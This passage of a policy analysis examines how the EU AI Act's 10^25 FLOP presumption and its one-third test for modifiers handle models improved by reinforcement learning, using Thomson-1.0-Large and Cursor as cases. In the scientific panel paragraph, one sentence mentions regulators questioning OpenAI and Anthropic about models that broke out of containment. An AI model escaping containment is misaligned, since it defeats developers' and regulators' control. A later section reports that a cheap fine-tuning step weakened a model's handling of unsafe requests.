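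Designation by the Commission works better than any compute count for models strengthened by low-compute RL, because benchmark results include whatever the RL added. But it comes late, since the provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. A provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP has those duties immediately. The Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. From six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

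Testing an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's cooperation, which helps with the Chinese models that matter most here. In October 2026 the Commission confirmed that its Joint Research Centre was evaluating Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Politico. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers, without negotiating special access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing several too. The Commission called the centre's work a scientific comparison that also covers American and European models. The results could supply evidence for a designation, though the report doesn't link the work to one.

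The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data had to provide them and detail how they comply with EU copyright rules. Another group, which the Commission has not named, received questions about safety and security, and Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Outsiders can't tell from these requests whether the AI Office places any of the Chinese open-weight models in the systemic-risk tier.

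The scientific panel was appointed only in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects when they met on 23 November. They had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. The account mentions no qualified alert or designation, and no designation appears to have become public by early December 2026.

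A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. This evidence can include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, its training techniques and the tools it is expected to use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission also considers how far the model's total compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Added safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present.

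This procedure could matter for a developer whose model crosses the threshold because of a large RL run in a narrow field. The model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and an equal amount of RL, all on coding, has a total of 1.2 × 10^25. That is only 20% above the threshold, and the developer could show that the model is ordinary at everything else. The developer's case would probably be weaker if the model were among the best at coding, since the ability to write software carries over to attacking it. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, so another RL run could reopen the question.

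The remaining option is for the Commission to change the rule. The Act lets it adjust the threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new law. The Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Lowering it to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered R1, but also DeepSeek-V3 before any reasoning training and every other model pretrained at that scale. Adding a benchmark would separate R1 from V3, but the developer wouldn't know the score until RL was well under way.

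The Commission had apparently used neither power by early December 2026, and it had not published a revised version of its July 2025 guidelines. The summer's amendments to the Act did not change the threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

### How much of a miss is due to reinforcement learning

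R1's total was low because DeepSeek had pretrained a good base model, DeepSeek-V3, with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. RL was not the reason for the low total, but it did produce the jump in AIME scores. Without that jump, there would have been much less reason to object that the presumption had missed the model, at least on mathematics.

Distillation can't explain much of that jump, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone. V3's pretraining data may have included some text written by other models, but V3 had that advantage before RL started.

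The threshold can also miss models because pretraining has become more efficient, even without RL. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model trained in mid-2026 would then need only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, when the Act was adopted. If danger is judged by the 2024 standard, a fixed threshold would miss a model it should catch. But the model might be unremarkable next to the best models of 2026, in which case the Act's moving definition would exclude it by design.

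The causes are harder to separate for the 2026 models because AISI measured what they can do and did not investigate how they learned it. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models. This is plausible because distilled models tend to do better on standard benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. GLM-5.2 came closer to the leaders on AISI's short tasks than on its network attacks, which would fit this explanation. But a shortage of RL on long tasks could produce the same pattern, and AISI can't tell whether models stalled in those attacks because they lacked cyber skills or couldn't sustain a long plan.

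If distillation contributed, it would be the hardest cause to detect by counting compute, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model.

RL probably does more to explain how R1 could be strong and still fall below the threshold than it will for later models. When RL used 1 to 4% as much compute as pretraining, it could greatly improve a model's reasoning while barely changing the total. If RL now uses as much compute as pretraining, it improves the model but also doubles the total, so any model pretrained with more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold. A strong model that stays below it would more likely do so because its base model took little compute to pretrain or because it learned from a good teacher model. The exception is a short RL run in a subject new to the model, where gains still take little compute.

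## Whether the one-third test catches developers who modify open models

The 10^25 presumption is based on the compute that went into one developer's model. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company can run more RL on them, and the AI Act leaves open whether that company becomes a provider too. The European Commission addressed this in section 3.2 of its July 2025 guidelines with the one-third test, which makes a company a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

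### How a modifier becomes a provider

The test covers only downstream modifiers, meaning organisations other than the original provider that are not working on its behalf. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model. An outside company that did the same training would have to check whether it had become the provider of a new model.

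It is easy to tell who modified an open-weight model, but harder when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service. In that case, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

The Commission took the underlying idea from EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, authorities may treat a product as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Likewise, a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification brings about "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The one-third figure is an indicative criterion for such a change. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, calls the significant change the core test and the compute figure a rule of thumb.

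The European Commission gives three reasons for imposing duties above the one-third threshold. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how it has changed. A modification that large probably used a lot of data, which raises copyright questions. And if the original model was already in the stricter tier, its provider could not have foreseen how someone else's training would change the risk.

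RL weakens the argument about data, because a company can use a great deal of RL compute on rollouts that the model generates itself, with little outside text beyond the tasks.

Most modifiers have light duties. A new provider documents only its modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence may not need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply.

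The duties are much heavier if the original model was in the stricter tier, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission, give its compute estimate to two significant figures, explain how it made the estimate, and meet the stricter tier's other duties.

### When the original's compute is unknown

The one-third test requires the original model's training compute, which developers of open-weight models often don't publish. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes this difficulty. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is in the stricter tier, and a third of 10^23, or 3.3 ×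 10^22, for any other general-purpose model.

Each fallback assumes that the original is the smallest model that would normally belong in its class. The assumption is mild for models in the stricter tier but severe for a general-purpose model just below it. If a developer published that its model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit for modifications would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If nobody could estimate the training compute, the limit would be 90 times lower.

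Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to make an estimate, and they can usually make a rough one. The developer of an open-weight model has to publish enough about its architecture for others to run it, which reveals the number of active parameters and leaves only the number of training tokens to guess. That guess could easily be off by more than the 30% error margin, and the Commission doesn't explain whether it would be good enough to avoid the fallback.

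A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute also needs to know which fallback applies. Outsiders can't tell from compute whether such a model passed 10^25, so they have to rely on the developer or the Commission to make its status known.

### What the Commission adds together

The one-third test compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original, but does not add them. A company that uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP therefore stays under the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

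According to the annex, the cumulative total for the 10^25 presumption must include the compute used to produce any existing weights a model starts from. But only providers have to notify, so this total matters only once the modifier has become a provider.

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 3 × 10^24, or 37.5%, becomes a provider. Its total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Commission presumes that its model belongs in the stricter tier. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 31%, also exceeds 10^25, with a total of 1.05 × 10^25, but by the indicative criterion it isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify anyone. The original developer doesn't have to either, because it stopped at 8 × 10^24.

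The Commission also gives no rule for successive modifiers. If one company adds 30% to an open model's training compute and another adds 30% to the result, the final version has had at least 60% more training compute than the original, but neither company has passed a third. It is unclear whether the second company's third is measured against the first company's version or the original open model. If each company measures against the version it starts from, the limit grows with each modification. Five companies in a row, each adding exactly a third, would then take a model from 3 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider. If every company measures against the first model, the total after five would be 8 × 10^24, and it would take eight companies to pass 10^25.

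One company could realistically keep training its own version of a model, though chains of five companies may never occur. Thomson Reuters, whose legal model is the best-documented example of a large modification, plans to base later generations on its own earlier checkpoints. Chen and colleagues expect the dependence on the open model to matter little after a few rounds. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and each round took as much compute as the first, two rounds would total 31% of the original's compute and three would total 46%. The company would then become a provider in the third round only if the Commission added the rounds together.

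### Thomson-1.0-Large

Thomson Reuters presented Thomson-1.0-Large in August 2026. The company built it by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had already been trained to reason and follow instructions. Chen and colleagues wanted to show that an institution can get close to the leading models by continuing to train an open one. At most three dozen engineers and scientists developed Thomson-1.0-Large and a smaller model in about three months, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any time.

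The final training run took about three weeks. It began with continued pretraining, followed by two short stages of preference optimisation and then the two stages of RL.

| Stage | B200 chips | Days | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 36,300 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 54% |
| Preference optimisation | 64 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^21 | 1% |
| RL, first stage, with judge models | 240 | 2.7 | 15,400 | 4.3 × 10^22 | 9% |
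| RL, second stage, with judge models | 256 | 5.7 | 35,100 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 35% |
| Total | | 20.9 | 87,842 | 4.6 × 10^23 | |

RL and its judges took 44% of the FLOP and 57% of the GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final run at under $450,000, or at most $5.12 per GPU-hour. The whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. The Commission lets developers leave out compute that only adds to their staff's knowledge, so the one-third test can count just the final run.

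### What the training changed

Chen and colleagues tested the original and the modified model on the same prompts, with scores out of 100.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 categories | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Harvey benchmark for legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten legal categories | 73.3 | 78.4 |
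| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |

The political neutrality, long documents and Harvey benchmark categories account for nearly two thirds of the rise in the overall average. The gain was small outside Thomson Reuters' own fields. The average of nine general categories rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but only from 76.0 to 76.9 without long documents.

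The modified model got worse at coding, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 54.0 to 48.3. It also did worse on robustness, which includes noticing that a legal question lacks necessary facts and refusing to rely on an overruled precedent when the user insists. In long research reports on law, tax and journalism, it covered more of what a good answer needed than Qwen3.5-397B did, but its factuality scores were one to three points lower on a 100-point scale.

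Chen and colleagues designed and ran almost all of these tests themselves, including 20 benchmarks they built in-house, and language models graded much of the work. In blind comparisons, lawyers and other experts preferred Thomson Reuters' system to each of five rivals 53 to 62% of the time. But the Thomson system could search the company's legal databases while the rivals had only the web, and the rivals did not include Qwen3.5-397B. The testing company Vals AI ran three benchmarks independently, but the published results compare a single answer from Thomson with a combination of several, so they don't measure the improvement over Qwen either.

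The company could also have gained much of the improvement without any training. On four groups of tasks, the original model averaged 71.2 when it wrote three answers and merged them into a fourth. Thomson-1.0-Large averaged 71.9 with one answer, at about a quarter of the cost per question. The training mostly made each later use cheaper. A test based on training compute doesn't account for the fact that the original model would have done almost as well with a larger inference budget.

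The two largest gains came mostly from a tiny amount of compute. Before the run in the table, Thomson Reuters had used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 210 GPU-hours, to change the original model's values and make Snowdon-1.0-Large. At the main run's price, that would have cost about $1,100. Snowdon already scored 85.3 on political neutrality and 74.6 on long documents. It also scored 14 points lower than Qwen3.5-397B on the Harvey benchmark, so the later training first had to make up that loss.

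The same small step lowered the score on adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to provoke unsafe answers, from 95.9 to 78.8. Later stages brought it back to 93.4. An automated judge graded these answers, and Chen and colleagues did not check its grades against human ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, a company used less than a sixtieth of the compute in the lower fallback to change how a large model handles dangerous requests. The Commission lists a significant change in systemic risk as grounds for treating a modifier as a provider, but such a change made with this little compute would fall below any limit near a third of the original model's training compute.

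### Thomson-1.0-Large under the one-third test

In their compute section, Chen and colleagues compare the run only with 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the model stays out of the stricter tier. They do not apply the one-third test there, and they leave out the compute Alibaba had already used, which the Commission's annex requires in the cumulative total. Their conclusion is still probably right. Alibaba's model has 17 billion active parameters, so it would have needed more than 90 trillion pretraining tokens to bring the total above 10^25 FLOP. The most heavily trained model in the Commission's list of small models processed 36 trillion.

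The result of the one-third test depends on Alibaba's figure. The costs below assume that a modifier pays what Thomson Reuters paid per reported operation.

| Training compute of the original | Limit for the modifier (FLOP) | Thomson's run relative to the limit | Cost of reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, outside the stricter tier | 3.3 × 10^22 | 14 times | $33,000 |
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 times | $330,000 |
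| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 46% | $1 million |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 23% | $2 million |
| Unknown, inside the stricter tier | 3.3 × 10^24 | 14% | $3.3 million |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3% | $13 million |

Thomson Reuters would be a provider if Alibaba had used less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, which by the architecture formula corresponds to pretraining on 13.5 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the formula gives about 29 trillion tokens. Thomson Reuters would therefore probably fall below the limit if it could use a reasonable estimate of Alibaba's compute, but would be far above it if the Commission required the fallback for models of unknown compute.

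The reported compute may be several times too high, because the two ways of calculating compute for the continued pretraining differ by a factor of twelve. The formula for that stage, combined with the low utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, gives a total of between 5 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the run. That is still 1.4 to 3.2 times the lower fallback threshold, and at most 4% of the compute of an original model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

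The Commission's narrower definition of training compute for models outside the stricter tier matters less. It would exclude the judges and the operations spent on generation, which were a quarter of the remaining RL operations if the model trained once on every rollout. The reported total would then fall to about 3.9 × 10^23, still nearly 12 times the lower fallback for Thomson Reuters.

### Better originals leave more room

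The limit is a fraction of the original model's training compute, so it rises with that compute. An RL run of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP is nearly half the limit for a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but only 3% of the limit for one trained with 4 × 10^25, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia derived Llama-Nemotron Ultra from that model and, by Epoch AI's estimate, could have repeated the RL stage more than 80 times before reaching a third of the compute Meta had used.

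At this scale the rule can treat the same amount of training very differently. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP enters the stricter tier. A company that uses the same amount for RL on an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP has used 27.5% of the original's compute, which is less than the one-third threshold. Under the indicative criterion it therefore has no provider duties, although it probably has the stronger model.

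RL by the original developer raises the allowance further, because that compute counts toward the original model's total. If Alibaba had pretrained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and then used another 3 × 10^24 for RL, outsiders could add up to 2 × 10^24 instead of 10^24. According to the split in Cursor's chart, Moonshot AI used as much compute to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5 as it had used to train K2, which doubled the amount Cursor could add before becoming a provider.

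The allowance is also largest for the models that RL is likely to improve most, since Shen and colleagues found that RL adds more to models with more pretraining. In the idealised example for o3, RL had made 88% of its gain by the time it reached a third of pretraining compute. Thomson Reuters worked with a model that already reasoned well, so RL could add only small gains in mathematics. A modifier that trains the model in a subject its developer had neglected would see rapid gains at first and could finish long before reaching the limit.

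At Thomson's prices, reaching the higher fallback would cost about $3.3 million. If the company overstated how many operations it used, each one cost more, and the total would be roughly $14 million to $33 million. Either amount is small for a large technology company, and a well-funded start-up could afford the lower one. A company could therefore keep its RL spending on a model in the stricter tier just below the cost of reaching the fallback and stay outside the rules for modifiers.

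### A modifier that the test would catch

The test does catch developers who modify open models when RL becomes the main part of training. Cursor reported that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. If Cursor measured compute in operations and the base model came from another developer, the modification used more than three times the one-third threshold.

The margin almost disappears if Cursor was comparing chip time. At 30% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in RL, equal GPU-hours mean that RL used exactly a third as many operations. Composer 1.5 would then be just over the one-third threshold, and a small counting error could put it under.

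Composer 2.5 is a clearer case, because Cursor is known to have started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot. Even if that ratio measures chip time and all of Cursor's training was RL, Cursor used 1.9 times as many operations as Moonshot, nearly six times the one-third limit. If the ratio instead measures operations and the base model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's own training used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would also put the model in the stricter tier.

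Cursor and Thomson Reuters both turned an open model into a better tool for professionals, and the one-third test separates them by how much compute they used relative to the original model's training. That is sensible if compute tracks how much a modification changes a model. Evidence from small RL runs suggests that compute is a poor measure of that change below one-third, where nearly all modifications fall.

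### Why the Commission set the line so high

In its answers on the guidelines, the European Commission describes modifiers as providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and says it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burden. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many businesses in the EU do not develop general-purpose models of their own. Even light paperwork could deter a company from adapting an open model for its customer service.

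The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". It expected more companies to meet the criterion as they used more compute to modify models. If the ratios are right, Composer 2 and 2.5 met it within a year of the guidelines.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training on the same data takes more operations for a larger model, roughly in proportion to its parameters, so a fixed limit would allow far more data for small models than for large ones. Thomson Reuters' experience fits this reasoning only loosely. It also trained a smaller model, from Qwen3.6-35B, using 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 35% of the compute it used for its large model, although Qwen3.6-35B has only 9% as many parameters as the large model's original. The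 gap may be narrower in active parameters, which matter more for compute. But the smaller model spent nearly twice as long in the first RL stage, so developers who modify small models may reach the limit sooner than the Commission's reasoning implies.

The lower fallback works against the aim of sparing small companies. At Thomson's prices, a company reaches it after spending about $33,000, and even with the corrected operation counts it would take only $140,000 to $330,000. Companies without the staff to estimate another developer's compute are the most likely to need the fallback. A large company can estimate that compute, defend the estimate and claim a limit many times higher.

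The remaining safeguard is case-by-case assessment. The one-third limit is only an indication of a significant change, so in principle the Commission could treat a company below it as a provider, or excuse one above it. The Commission explicitly allows such exceptions to its 10^23 criterion, under which a model may exceptionally be general-purpose with less compute, or not be general-purpose with more. Section 3.2 contains no equivalent sentence about modifiers, and the Commission's published answers tie provider status "specifically" to using more than a third. A company below the limit could therefore reasonably argue that it had relied on it.

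Technology's Legal Edge reads "significant change" as something to be judged case by case. On that reading, Thomson-1.0-Large would be hard to classify. Its scores on legal work and long documents rose a lot, while its scores on mathematics and general reasoning barely changed and its coding scores fell. The guidelines do not specify how large a change has to be, or whether a gain in one profession is enough.

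The AI Office would also need evidence of the change. The provider of a general-purpose model must normally document its training and evaluation results and hand them over on request, but a modifier below the limit has no such duty. Chen and colleagues published their results voluntarily. If a company didn't, officials would have to test the original and modified models themselves, and they would first need a reason to suspect that a small training run had made an important difference.
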